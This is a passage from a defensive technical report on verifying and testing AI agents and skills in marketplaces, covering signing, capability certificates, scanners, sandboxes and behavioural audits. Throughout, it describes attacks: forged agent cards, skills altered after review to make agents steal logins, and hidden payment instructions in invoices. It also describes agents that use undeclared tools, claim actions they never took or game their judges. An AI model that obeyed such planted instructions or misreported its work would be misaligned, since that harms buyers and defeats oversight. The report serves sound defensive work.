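The signer next computes the hash of the canonical text, normally with SHA-256, and signs it with a private key. In A2A, the signature goes into the card itself and can include a web address for the matching public key. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. The impostor can then sign the copy with a new key and publish that key on their own website. The signature will be valid, so Ghumare insists that checking a signature and deciding whether to trust the signer are separate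 steps. An operator that has verified the invoice firm's domain should rely on the keys listed there instead of the address in the card. It should accept a manifest under com.example only if the signer used a key listed by example.com or was an automated build that the firm had registered in advance.

Many publishers would rather not keep a private key, since someone could steal it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) instead signs agent cards using Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The publisher's build system on GitHub sends Sigstore's certificate authority the same kind of short-lived token that npm accepts for publishing. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a newly made key to that build workflow. The workflow signs the card with the key, then discards the key.

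Sigstore also records the signature and the certificate in a public log. Anyone can add entries, but nobody can delete them. If a buyer installs the agent a month later, the certificate will have expired long before, but the log entry shows that it was valid at the time of signing. The publisher can also watch the log for signatures made in its name. An attacker who signs a false manifest with a hijacked workflow can't avoid creating a log entry, but somebody has to check the log to notice it.

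At installation, the buyer's software repeats the calculation and compares the results. Red Hat built this check into Rossoctl, open-source software for managing agents on a cluster of machines. Rossoctl verifies the signature against the certificate, confirms the log entry, and compares the signer with the repository and workflow that the administrator expects. Without the last comparison, the check would be almost worthless, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own workflow. As the npm flaw showed, this comparison should use the repository's permanent number and not just its name.

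### Build records for agents and skills in 2026

A signature on a manifest does not show how the file was produced. *Verified Builds* explains that Sigstore handles the signing, while SLSA describes the file's origin. An SLSA provenance statement records the source repository, the exact version of the code and the system that built the file. It uses the format of in-toto, a common standard for attestations about software.

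Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a design that signs an agent's card when the agent starts running, using a certificate that identifies the running program. The signature shows that the card belongs to the program that serves it. But someone who had broken into the build system could put an altered card into a genuine program, and the check would still pass. To close this gap, Red Hat published a solution in August that also signs the card with Sigstore at build time and adds an SLSA statement.

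To let teams adopt signing gradually, Rossoctl accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature, even in its strict mode, and blocks only those whose signature fails verification. Anyone able to overwrite a stored card could therefore presumably bypass the check by deleting the signature. A marketplace can prevent this by refusing unsigned versions once a publisher has signed one.

The tools are also new. The Sigstore project's library for signing agent cards carries a warning that nobody has reviewed its code or audited its security. A small tool called Toolmark hashes a skill's manifest and all its files, signs the result, and has the agent's software check the signature before it loads the text. *Ed25519 signing for AI agent skills* (devashi-sh.pages.dev), which describes Toolmark, says that a language model also checks for suspicious patterns before publication, because a signature doesn't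 make a skill safe.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires a file hash for only one kind of tool-server package, the MCP bundle. A container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) can be identified by a version label or a hash. The hash is better because whoever controls the image store can usually move a label to a different image.

In 2026, an auditor can't assume that an agent or a skill has a signature or a build record, since signing an agent card is optional. A release with a valid build record can still be malicious, as the npm attacks showed.

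### Checking again when the agent runs

The package, the model or a tool may change in the days or months between installation and a run. WebAgents deals with this through a document called a Run Plan. When the user approves a package, the software records hashes and identifiers in the plan for the package, its signer, the chosen model, the approved tools and the personal data the user has released. It checks all of these again immediately before execution. If anything differs from the plan, the software won't start the run until the user approves a new one.

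Fenoglio and colleagues tested the design with 716 deliberate violations, including altered packages, expired consent and unapproved tools. The software blocked all of them and accepted all 295 harmless comparison runs. Without the check that runs just before execution, it caught only 31% of the violations that involved a change after approval. This drop is the study's best evidence for checking twice. The perfect score deserves more caution because the researchers wrote the violations themselves and ran them against simulated models and services. The checks took less than half a second for a typical run.

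Microsoft applies a similar idea to tool servers on Windows. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the bundle to list every tool, with its description and the format of its inputs and outputs. What the server reports when it runs must match that list exactly, or the server can no longer run in the default mode. This check would catch a tool provider who rewords a description to make a model call the tool more often, but not one who rewrites the code and leaves the description unchanged. The feature is a pre-release, and agents can't yet use servers from these bundles on Windows unless the user lowers a security setting.

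### Capability-bound certificates

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) proposes extending the run-time check to every request an agent makes. It addresses a weakness in ordinary credentials, which identify an agent but not its tools. For example, an organisation might certify an agent to write and test code, and the agent might later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials would remain valid even though nobody had approved it to browse the web. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation.

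Zhou's remedy is a certificate that becomes useless as soon as the tools change. It extends X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use. Besides the agent's identity, its public key and the dates of validity, the certificate contains the provider, name and version of the model. It also contains limits on what the agent may access and delegate, a statement of how reproducible its output is, and a hash of its whole tool set:

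$$H^{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}\Big(\text{canonical}\big(\{(\text{id}_i,\ \text{ver}_i,\ h_i,\ P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of tools, and for each tool *i* the list holds an identifier, a version, a hash *h<sub>i</sub>* and the permissions *P<sub>i</sub>*. For open-source tools, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the hash of the source code. At any later time *t*, the verifier computes the same hash for the tools that the agent has at that moment, and grants access only if

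$$H(t) = H^{\text{cert}}$$

If the invoice agent gains a fourth tool or a new version of its mail reader, the two values differ, and the accounting system rejects the agent until a person or organisation certifies the new set of tools.

When an agent asks to use a credential, such as the login for the accounting system, the verifier goes through four phases:

1. It checks the chain of certificates. The chain has to begin with an issuer that the verifier trusts, every signature has to be valid, and no certificate may grant more than the one above it.
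2. It computes the hash of the current tool set and compares it with the certified hash.
3. It compares the sensitivity of the requested credential with the highest level that the agent's certificate permits.
4. It checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

A failure in any phase means refusal. On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, verification took about 97 microseconds. The whole procedure, including a signed record of the interaction, added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so checking every call adds little delay.

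Zhou also tried the system on a working team of five agents. The system detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool whose code had changed under the same name, and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. As with WebAgents, the designer of the defence also chose the attacks.

The hash deliberately excludes the user's context, meaning the conversation, stored memories and preferences. Zhou argues that tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while context determines which of those actions the agent chooses and changes with every interaction. If the hash covered context, every new invoice would invalidate the certificate. But excluding context means a hidden instruction in an invoice leaves the hash unchanged. The framework's records can be used to trace such an attack afterwards, though Zhou does not claim that the framework prevents one.

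The publisher's standing instructions change as seldom as tools do, but the certificate has no separate field for them. The invoice firm could delete the sentence about unmatched invoices and keep a valid certificate, unless it had packaged its instructions as one of the hashed items. A marketplace that adopts the scheme should add a hash of the instructions.

How much the comparison proves also depends on who computes the current hash. In Zhou's demonstration, a separate program between the agent and its tools does the checking. In a more private variant, the agent itself computes the hash and proves that it matches the certificate without revealing its tools. This suits publishers who want to keep their tool list secret, and verification still takes only about 14 milliseconds. But a compromised agent could presumably compute the hash from the old tool list while using a new one, and a buyer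 who can't see the tools can't judge whether they are reasonable.

Updates are the main practical burden. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 new certificates a year. Zhou considers this negligible, and it is little work for a computer, but somebody must authorise each change, and a person with ten approvals a week will soon click "yes" out of habit. Zhou suggests using version ranges to reduce the number, so that a certificate for version 2.0 of a search tool also covers later 2.x versions. Like the wildcard, though to a lesser degree, a range admits code that nobody had seen when the certificate was issued. For the invoice agent, a range might be acceptable for the tool that reads purchase orders, but the payment tool should have an exact version.

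Some tools are too general for the hash to reveal much. For example, a manifest can correctly record that an agent can run any code it writes, but the reader can't tell from this what the code will do. The operator can confine such a tool to an isolated environment or monitor it closely as it runs.

### Remote tools and hosted agents

The publisher of the invoice agent never sees the code behind its payment tool, which runs on the accounting company's servers. In such cases, Zhou's scheme uses a hash of the tool's public description, which covers its name, its version and the form of its inputs and outputs. Suppose the accounting company changes its code so that drafts under €1,000 go out automatically. The description stays the same, so the hash does too and every signature in the chain is still valid, but an agent that could only draft payments now makes them. Such a change can be detected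 only through the tool's behaviour, if at all, so testing has to cover it.

The problem is worse for a hosted agent, because the publisher can display the signed manifest for version 1.4.0 while its servers run 1.5.0. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry verifies that whoever submits a hosted server has the right to use its name, but not that they control its web address. A server called com.example/invoice-matcher may therefore run on a domain unrelated to example.com, and several publishers may list the same address under different names. An operator can at least require the address to be on the verified domain, or ask the publisher to prove separately that it controls the address.

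The buyer can narrow the gap by letting a hosted agent reach the mailbox and the accounting system only through a gateway that the buyer controls. The buyer can then block any tool that isn't listed in the manifest, whatever version of the agent the publisher is running. The buyer still can't tell from the gateway which model or instructions the publisher uses, or what happens to the invoices once they arrive on the publisher's servers.

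### What hardware attestation adds

Some processors can provide evidence of what a remote server is running. They offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, can't read or alter. As a program loads into this area, the processor computes a hash of it. The processor then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer and sends both the hash and the signature to whoever requests them. A buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the one in the manifest. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the server has loaded the version that the marketplace reviewed.

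An ordinary signature can't make this connection for a hosted agent. The environment also protects the buyer's data from the publisher's own staff, provided that the reviewed program doesn't send the data elsewhere. Intel and Arm make processors with such environments, and Nvidia offers a comparable feature on its H100 chips for AI. Zhou writes that most networked language model services lack the necessary hardware set-up. In a typical case, then, the invoice firm could attest its own program, but the program would send each decision to a model that nobody has attested.

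An attested agent can also acquire new tools after it starts, because the processor measures the program as it loads, not what it connects to later. Zhou therefore treats hardware attestation as an addition to the tool-set hash and the record of actions. The accounting company's server remains outside the protected area unless the company attests it too. The buyer has to trust the chip maker, its supply chain and the chip's design instead of the publisher.

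Cryptography can prove, without special hardware, that a particular model produced a particular answer. In BAID, a system Zhou uses for comparison, one such proof takes about 120 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If the invoice agent makes 20 decisions per invoice and each needs its own proof, a single payment draft requires about 40 minutes of computing.

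## Reviewing an agent before it is listed

A signed manifest establishes which agent the publisher has submitted and what it should be able to do. The operator still has to find out whether the files contain anything harmful and whether the agent keeps to its declaration when it runs. A review of the invoice agent could have five steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Software checks the manifest's form. Every required field must be there, the hashes must match the files, and the signature must belong to the verified publisher.
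2. Scanners search the code, the standing instructions and any attached skills for malware and suspicious wording.
3. The operator runs the agent in a test environment with invented invoices and orders, and a copy of the accounting system that can't move money.
4. Software compares the agent's tool calls in those runs with the manifest.
5. A person examines requests for risky permissions and anything the earlier steps left unclear.

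A submission that fails one step goes back to the publisher before anyone spends time on the next. Microsoft follows a similar order when it certifies MCP servers for its Copilot assistants. Software first checks the format and completeness of the package. Reviewers then try each tool, using login details from the publisher, to confirm that it does what its documentation describes. If a server uses AI or acts on users' data, they also test it in normal, unusual and hostile scenarios, and the publisher has to fix any unsafe behaviour before approval. Publishers may submit their own test results, which Microsoft says can speed up the review significantly.

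### Microsoft's store rules

Microsoft's rules for agents in Microsoft 365, its office software, begin with the manifest's wording. The manifest must not contain instructional phrases such as "ignore", "delete", "new instructions" or "if the user says X". The agent's description, instructions and suggested prompts must not contain web addresses, emojis or hidden characters. Copilot's model reads this text, so a sentence in a product description can act as a command.

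A program can check for banned words almost instantly, but crudely. Read literally, the rule excludes the harmless instruction "Ignore invoices that are already paid", and a malicious publisher could evade it by writing "disregard" instead. Microsoft's list of examples ends with "and so on", so its reviewers presumably have some discretion.

A marketplace can also check what an agent's instructions mean. Microsoft runs what it calls responsible-AI validation when somebody publishes an agent, and again when the agent processes a user's request. An agent fails if it encourages harmful acts, provokes arguments, tries to get around the model's guidelines or infringes copyright. Microsoft's example is a travel assistant called CityRanker, whose instructions tell it to promote cities known for extremist groups and suggest that users join them. The publisher must rewrite the text before releasing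 the agent. A check like this catches openly harmful instructions, but it would do little about a politely worded invoice agent that sends a copy of every invoice to a competitor.

Microsoft also limits where an agent may connect. Calls to an MCP server must use an encrypted connection, must not redirect, and must go to the publisher's verified domain or one of its subdomains. With a few named exceptions, the manifest can't include domains outside the publisher's control. The MCP Registry lacks this protection, so a server listed there under one firm's name can run at an unrelated address.

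The limit is awkward for the invoice agent because its payment tool runs on the accounting company's servers. The firm could pass the calls through its own domain, but the firm would then see more of the buyer's data. Otherwise the accounting company would have to publish the tool itself. For certified MCP servers, Microsoft doesn't let a publisher directly submit a service that somebody else owns.

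While it is running, the agent must ask for the user's explicit permission before making any server call. This gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, but a user who approves calls out of habit may miss it. The agent must also respond within nine seconds. This rule is mainly for the user's convenience, and it could discourage a publisher from adding a slow second check of each answer.

Microsoft requires publishers to supply test accounts or a complete test environment and to keep them working for as long as the product is in its store. It uses them for continuous health checks. Any marketplace could copy this requirement, since an operator can't retest a hosted agent without a working account. But a publisher can recognise its own test account and run a better-behaved version for it, so the operator should sometimes also test through an ordinary customer account.

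### Scanning code and text

ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, checks skills with three scanners. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about seventy antivirus engines, which are best at recognising known malware. A static analyser searches the code and text for risky patterns, such as a command that deletes files, without running anything. Nvidia's SkillSpector uses a language model to check, among other things, whether a skill requests more authority than its purpose requires. Another language model then uses these results and information about the skill's origin to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

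*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 82% of those were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 by all three. Of the 206 skills that the final model labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14, and no scanner had flagged the remaining 50 or so.

These figures don't measure each scanner's accuracy, because no human confirmed the labels and the model that assigned them had the scanners' results as input. Koc and colleagues work for ClawHub's foundation and Nvidia, so they were also studying their own products. But the small overlap between the scanners' results doesn't depend on the labels. A marketplace that used only VirusTotal or only the static analyser would miss about 90% of the skills that the other two scanners flag. With SkillSpector alone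 it would miss about 30%, but SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills.

Scanners have to read ordinary language as well as code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and 84% of the individual problems in those skills were in the main instruction file.

Malicious skills are rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than a scanner's test scores suggest. If a share *π* of all skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the probability that a flagged skill really is malicious is

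$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) introduces a scanner that caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Half the skills in that test were malicious, but Liu and colleagues found a rate of only 160 in 100,000. At that rate, scanning 100,000 skills would catch about 146 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

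The same study compared five scanners on two collections of skills. AgentSkillsScanner missed far more malicious skills than the leader on the first collection but caught the most on the second. Operators choosing a scanner should therefore test it on past submissions to their own marketplace rather than rely on a published score.

Checking a skill against the project it belongs to can remove many false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They took 2,887 flagged cases from GitHub and checked whether each skill fitted the documentation and code of the project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that reads passwords is alarming on its own but normal in a password manager's project. An attacker can evade this check by copying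 an entire genuine project, and one did so in July 2026.

Operators also need to know what a scanner did not examine. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill on ClawHub with a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits, yet the skill's audit page showed a pass. If a scanner skips a file, the marketplace should count the check as failed.

### Running the agent in a test environment

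A scanner can find code that might steal a password, but running the product can show whether it does. Liu and colleagues first searched their 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and planted fake passwords and keys for it to find. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed the 157 malicious skills. The process took about 72 hours on one large server, so a marketplace could afford it.

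The sandbox missed some attacks because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, 93% contained code that waited for a trigger and had never run. About 2% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the study missed around 80 attacks, half as many as it confirmed.

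To test the invoice agent, the operator could plant a second mailbox that the agent has no reason to open, and an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. An attempt to open the mailbox or use the new account would be a clear warning. The test should use the model version named in the manifest and include several days of simulated work. The test environment should also block and record any connection to an undeclared address.

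### How AgentTrust compares behaviour with a declaration

Testing a running agent requires deciding which requests to give it and how to judge what it does. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool for this. The tool reads an agent's declared skills, generates test requests called probes, and examines both the agent's replies and its actions.

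There are three kinds of probe. Red Hat uses a weather agent to illustrate them, and similar ones would work for the invoice agent:

| Probe | Weather agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | What's the weather in Paris? | Match this week's invoices to their orders |
| Out of scope | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow at 2pm | Book a flight to Milan |
| Near miss | How much snow did Boston get last winter? | Which supplier raised its prices most this year? |

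A near miss is a request that uses the vocabulary of the agent's job but asks for something outside it. For example, if a weather agent's declared skill is looking up current conditions, a request for a total for last winter is a near miss. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around these requests.

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1, using separate criteria for each kind of probe. AgentTrust then checks the trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. It uses the in-scope probes to learn which tools the agent normally calls, and a language model decides whether each of those tools fits a declared skill.

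This last step needs a model's judgement because the agent cards that AgentTrust reads describe skills in words and don't list tools. A marketplace with a full manifest could compare tool names and hashes directly, which is faster and less error-prone.

AgentTrust looks for three patterns of violation, including scope leakage and behavioural-textual divergence. Scope leakage occurs when an agent takes on a request it should refuse. For example, the weather agent, when asked for hiking trails near Denver, fetches the weather and recommends some trails. Behavioural-textual divergence occurs when an agent's reply doesn't match its actions. The invoice agent might politely refuse to discuss salaries after opening the payroll file with a tool it never declared, and anyone who read only the reply would give it a high score.

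Parametric override means that the agent answers from what its model learned in training when it should have used a tool. The invoice agent would do this if it reported that an invoice matched an order without looking at the orders. Its answer would be a guess, even if it were correct.

The trace can lower the judge's score but never raise it. For a probe with a text score of 0.9, the results are:

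| What the trace contains | Rule | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | The text score stands | 0.9 |
| A declared tool, used for a request outside the agent's scope | Half the text score | 0.45 |
| No tool call where the agent normally makes one | Zero for the probe | 0 |
| An undeclared tool | Zero for the probe and for the whole agent | 0 |

AgentTrust leaves out probes in which a tool fails for technical reasons, since these reflect the tool's reliability and not the agent's conduct.

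Suppose the invoice agent gets a text score of 0.9 on each of five probes. If it uses a declared tool out of scope once, that probe's score falls to 0.45. Red Hat doesn't give its formula for the total, but a simple average would be 0.81. If the agent calls even one undeclared tool, its total is zero.

This rule is harsh on a publisher that forgot to declare a harmless calculator, but the publisher can easily add the tool to the manifest and resubmit. The 50% penalty may be too lenient for an agent that handles money. If someone asks what an early payment would save and the agent drafts the payment, it has used a declared tool, and an average score could hide the mistake. An operator should fail a payment agent outright for drafting a payment nobody requested.

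Red Hat acknowledges several limits. AgentTrust tests single exchanges, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes wrong during a long conversation. The judge may share the weaknesses of the agent's model, and a dishonest agent could write replies designed to get a favourable verdict. If an agent has dozens of tools, the in-scope probes may never trigger some legitimate ones, which makes normal behaviour harder to establish. AgentTrust also detects violations only after they have happened.

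The operator may see only a hosted agent's replies. In that case, the operator can't detect a hidden tool call unless the agent has to reach its tools through a gateway that the operator controls during the test. Even with full traces, the operator needs to repeat each probe, because a single run is little evidence of how often an agent misbehaves.

### How ASSERT turns written policies into tests

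AgentTrust checks an agent against its publisher's declaration, so it doesn't test any rule the publisher left out. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) introduced ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing) in June. This tool starts from the tester's own rules and is also open source.

The user describes the required behaviour in a configuration file. ASSERT turns the description into specific, measurable requirements, generates scenarios to test them, runs the agent, and has a judge assess the results. An operator's policy might be "Never draft a payment for an invoice that matches no order." Suitable scenarios would include an invoice with a mistyped order number, an invoice for an order already paid in full, and a user who insists that the order will arrive tomorrow.

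ASSERT saves the scenarios, the agent's outputs and the judge's reasons, so a reviewer can see why an agent failed. After the publisher fixes a fault, the operator reruns the tests and compares the results. Microsoft's announcement has no figures on how often the judge agrees with human reviewers, so reviewers would be wise to read a sample of the judge's reasons, including some for tests the agent passed.

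The tests also depend on the policy. If its only instruction is to "handle payments responsibly", ASSERT's tests will rest on a guess about what that means. Publishers can use ASSERT too and may adjust an agent until it passes the scenarios they have seen. The operator should therefore generate its own scenarios and keep some private.

### What a human reviewer should see

In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has examined it. They work for Snyk, a security company that sells scanning tools, and their scanner reported critical findings in 534 of 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. At that rate, the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub study would require about 9,000 manual reviews, and updates would add more.

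It makes more sense to choose which skills a person reviews by the damage a mistake could cause. The same scan found that 8.7% of skills on ClawHub had direct access to money. A marketplace of ClawHub's size could have a person review all of these, nearly 6,000 skills, and use the sandbox to narrow down the rest.

A person would review the invoice agent even if its scan were perfect, because it reads documents from strangers and can prepare payments. The reviewer should check that the accounting login itself blocks drafts above €5,000, ask whether the agent can pay a bank account that isn't on file, and read the Italian invoice skill. An auditor will later need the reviewer's name, the version reviewed and the reasons for the decision.

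### How many malicious skills researchers found in 2026

Estimates of the share of malicious skills ranged from 17% to well under 1%. The highest came from the security company Bitdefender in early February and covered skills from OpenClaw's first few weeks, according to Unit 42. Koi, another security company, counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub and later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. Red Hat's figure of 12% for the same marketplace matches Koi's first count.

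Larger studies found much lower rates. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered three marketplaces.

| Source | Skills examined | Method | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, a security company | 2,857 | Its own audit of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, at a security company | 3,984 | Scan, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
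| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Language model's label, with no human check | 206 | 0.31% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Scan, then manual review of all 620 flagged skills | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Pattern search, sandbox, two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | 134,934 | Scan, then manual review of a sample of flagged skills | 82 that hid their purpose | 0.06% |

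These shares don't show that skills became safer during the year, because Koi examined one marketplace around the time of a large attack, while Liu and colleagues collected their skills from two other registries in January. Studies that check only what a scanner flags miss whatever it fails to detect, so their totals are minimums.

A few attackers can also be responsible for many malicious skills. Liu and colleagues traced 54% of their confirmed cases to a single attacker. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflect a few large campaigns. Blocking one publisher can therefore remove dozens of skills at once, provided the publisher can't return under another name.

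Screening didn't keep out every harmful skill. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. Unit 42 found five harmful skills still available on ClawHub between February and May, after the marketplace had added scanning. Two of these made money for their authors at other people's expense, for instance by steering users toward financial products through the author's referral links. Antivirus software isn't designed to detect this, so a reviewer has to check who benefits from the skill.

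### Skills that became harmful after listing

A skill can also be harmless during review and change later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents such a case on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. In early July 2026 an attacker copied the whole public project of a popular AI tool and published it under a very similar name. The copied skills were still clean when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added instructions to a secondary file that led agents to run a program that steals login details. Someone who reread only the main file would have found no harmful command.

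Zenity, a security company, noticed the skills on 1 August. By the next day, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the group, a total across related skills and not a count of individual users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download figures can be inflated, and one of the copied skills already showed 2,264 installs on the first day in Zenity's record.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but users still had to delete installed copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The attacker had also placed two harmful packages on PyPI. Defenders spotted the first within two hours and the second within one, while the harmful skills stayed up for three weeks. This is probably partly because scanners can check each PyPI release as a new upload, whereas skills.sh points to outside repositories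 whose contents can change at any time.

A listing can change hands in this way too. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 121 listed skills depended on seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could have taken over. Recycled repository names created a similar risk for npm.

In June the security company AIR demonstrated that a skill can become unsafe after a scan even if the skill itself doesn't change. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), AIR published a skill that directed agents to an outside web page, which AIR could rewrite after the scan. Every scanner it tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, rated the skill safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts, and that it collected only users' email addresses.

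*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the test to AIR's report, *The Story of Skills* by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, and to public GitHub records. It notes that AIR sells security products, and the number of agents is AIR's own figure. The weakness doesn't depend on that number. The skill's own text contained no harmful code, so a scanner that examined only the submitted files had little to find.

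### Rules for updates, outside content and listings

A marketplace can prevent unnoticed changes to an agent after review by keeping a copy of the files it reviewed and giving buyers only that copy. Each new version then needs its own review. Software can repeat the automated steps, and a person needs to look only if an update changes the instructions, adds a tool or connection, or widens a data scope. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* took about five seconds for a typical skill, so that step should not delay an urgent security fix for long.

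Microsoft's rules on when a product must be certified again vary by product. The publisher of a certified MCP server has to resubmit it after adding tools or making "significant changes", which leaves the publisher to decide what is significant. Every update to a certified visual in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting software, needs certification. Apps built on its Dataverse data platform need recertification within six months of their last successful publication. The Power BI rule is the safest of the three for an agent that drafts payments.

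Content from outside the package needs its own rule because it can change without an update to the package. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub relied on code or instructions from outside addresses while running, so a marketplace could ban this practice without losing many products. Publishers who need an outside page can copy it into the package, where the hash will cover it.

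A complete ban on outside material would block more legitimate uses, since 17.7% of the skills fetched things like web pages or social media posts, often for good reasons. The invoice agent couldn't work without reading suppliers' invoices. In such cases the operator should require the publisher to name the sources, and limit the agent's tools so that a hidden instruction can do little damage.

The listing page should state what the operator checked, on which version and when. An entry for the invoice agent could read: "On 3 December 2026, we scanned the files of version 1.4.0 and tested the agent. A reviewer approved its payment permissions. We have not examined the accounting company's code." If the operator only ran a scanner, the page should say that and avoid the word "verified".

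## Measuring the pass rate

The pass rate is the usual measure of how often an agent succeeds. It is the share of test runs in which the agent met the stated success criteria. Buyers can't work it out from a listing that says only that the marketplace tested the agent. Although the pass rate is simple to calculate, it is easy to misread because it depends on which tasks the tester chose, what counted as success and how often the agent tried each task.

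Microsoft leaves most of these decisions to publishers. *Quality and evaluation framework for successful AI apps and agents* (Colon, 2026) makes the publisher responsible for designing and running the tests and setting the thresholds. Customers then have to confirm that the product works with their own data. This is reasonable as quality control, but buyers can't compare pass rates between competing products when each publisher chooses its own tests and thresholds. To produce comparable rates, the marketplace operator or an independent laboratory has to run the same tasks on both products.

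### Choosing the tasks

Real use is the best source of tasks. Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio* recommends using old tickets, emails and chat logs, and adding a permanent test for every known failure. For the invoice agent, the operator could ask a few finance departments for past invoices and change the names and account numbers. Most would be routine, but some would involve part deliveries, credit notes or mistyped order numbers. Each kind should appear about as often as it does in practice, so that the pass rate reflects the work buyers would give the agent.

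The requests should also be worded the way people would actually write them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded each task's instructions without changing their meaning, and many models did worse. The same models mostly handled simulated technical faults well.

A second set of tasks should cover difficult situations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, lists the kinds to include: requests at or beyond the edge of the agent's job, failed tools, contradictory instructions, outdated data, hidden instructions in outside documents, and cases in which the agent should stop and ask. The results of this set should appear on a separate line. If the operator mixed 20 hostile invoices into 50 routine ones, a buyer could not tell from the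 combined pass rate how well the agent handles either kind.

Microsoft advises teams to start with a dozen good test cases instead of hundreds of mediocre ones. That is sound advice for finding faults, but a dozen cases are too few to measure a pass rate. An agent that passes all 12 could still have a true pass rate of 76%.

### Deciding what counts as success

An agent can report that it has drafted a payment when it hasn't, so the test has to check the data as well as the reply. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this in Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. After each run, software checks that the right records changed and nothing else did. In 30 of the tasks, it also checks the agent's final message. A run passes only if it passes every check.

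For the invoice agent, the software would look for exactly one new draft, with the right supplier, amount, order number and bank account, and no other change in the accounting system. Another check would confirm that the agent's message to the clerk doesn't claim a match the agent never made. The agent may open the invoice or the order first, since either route can lead to the correct draft.

In about 10% of Thinkingbox's failed runs, averaged across models, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success.

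Every run must start from a fresh copy of the data. If the draft from the first run is still there, the agent may rightly refuse to pay the same invoice again, and the test will record a failure.

Vague instructions can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote task instructions to spell out the success criteria. The share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent passed three times in a row rose from 45% to 58%. But real clerks give vague instructions, and a good agent asks them what they mean. Thinkingbox allows for this with a simulated user who holds back some facts until the agent asks.

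Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A person should therefore recheck any task that an agent fails every time.

A marketplace should count forbidden actions separately from the pass rate. The invoice agent might open the payroll mailbox and then match an invoice perfectly, and the pass rate would record only the match. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score so that high marks elsewhere can't hide them. Hsu and colleagues go further and refuse to issue a profile to any agent that misses a safety minimum, however good its average. The count should include attempts that the test environment blocked, since a buyer with looser settings might not block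 them.

### How precise a pass rate is

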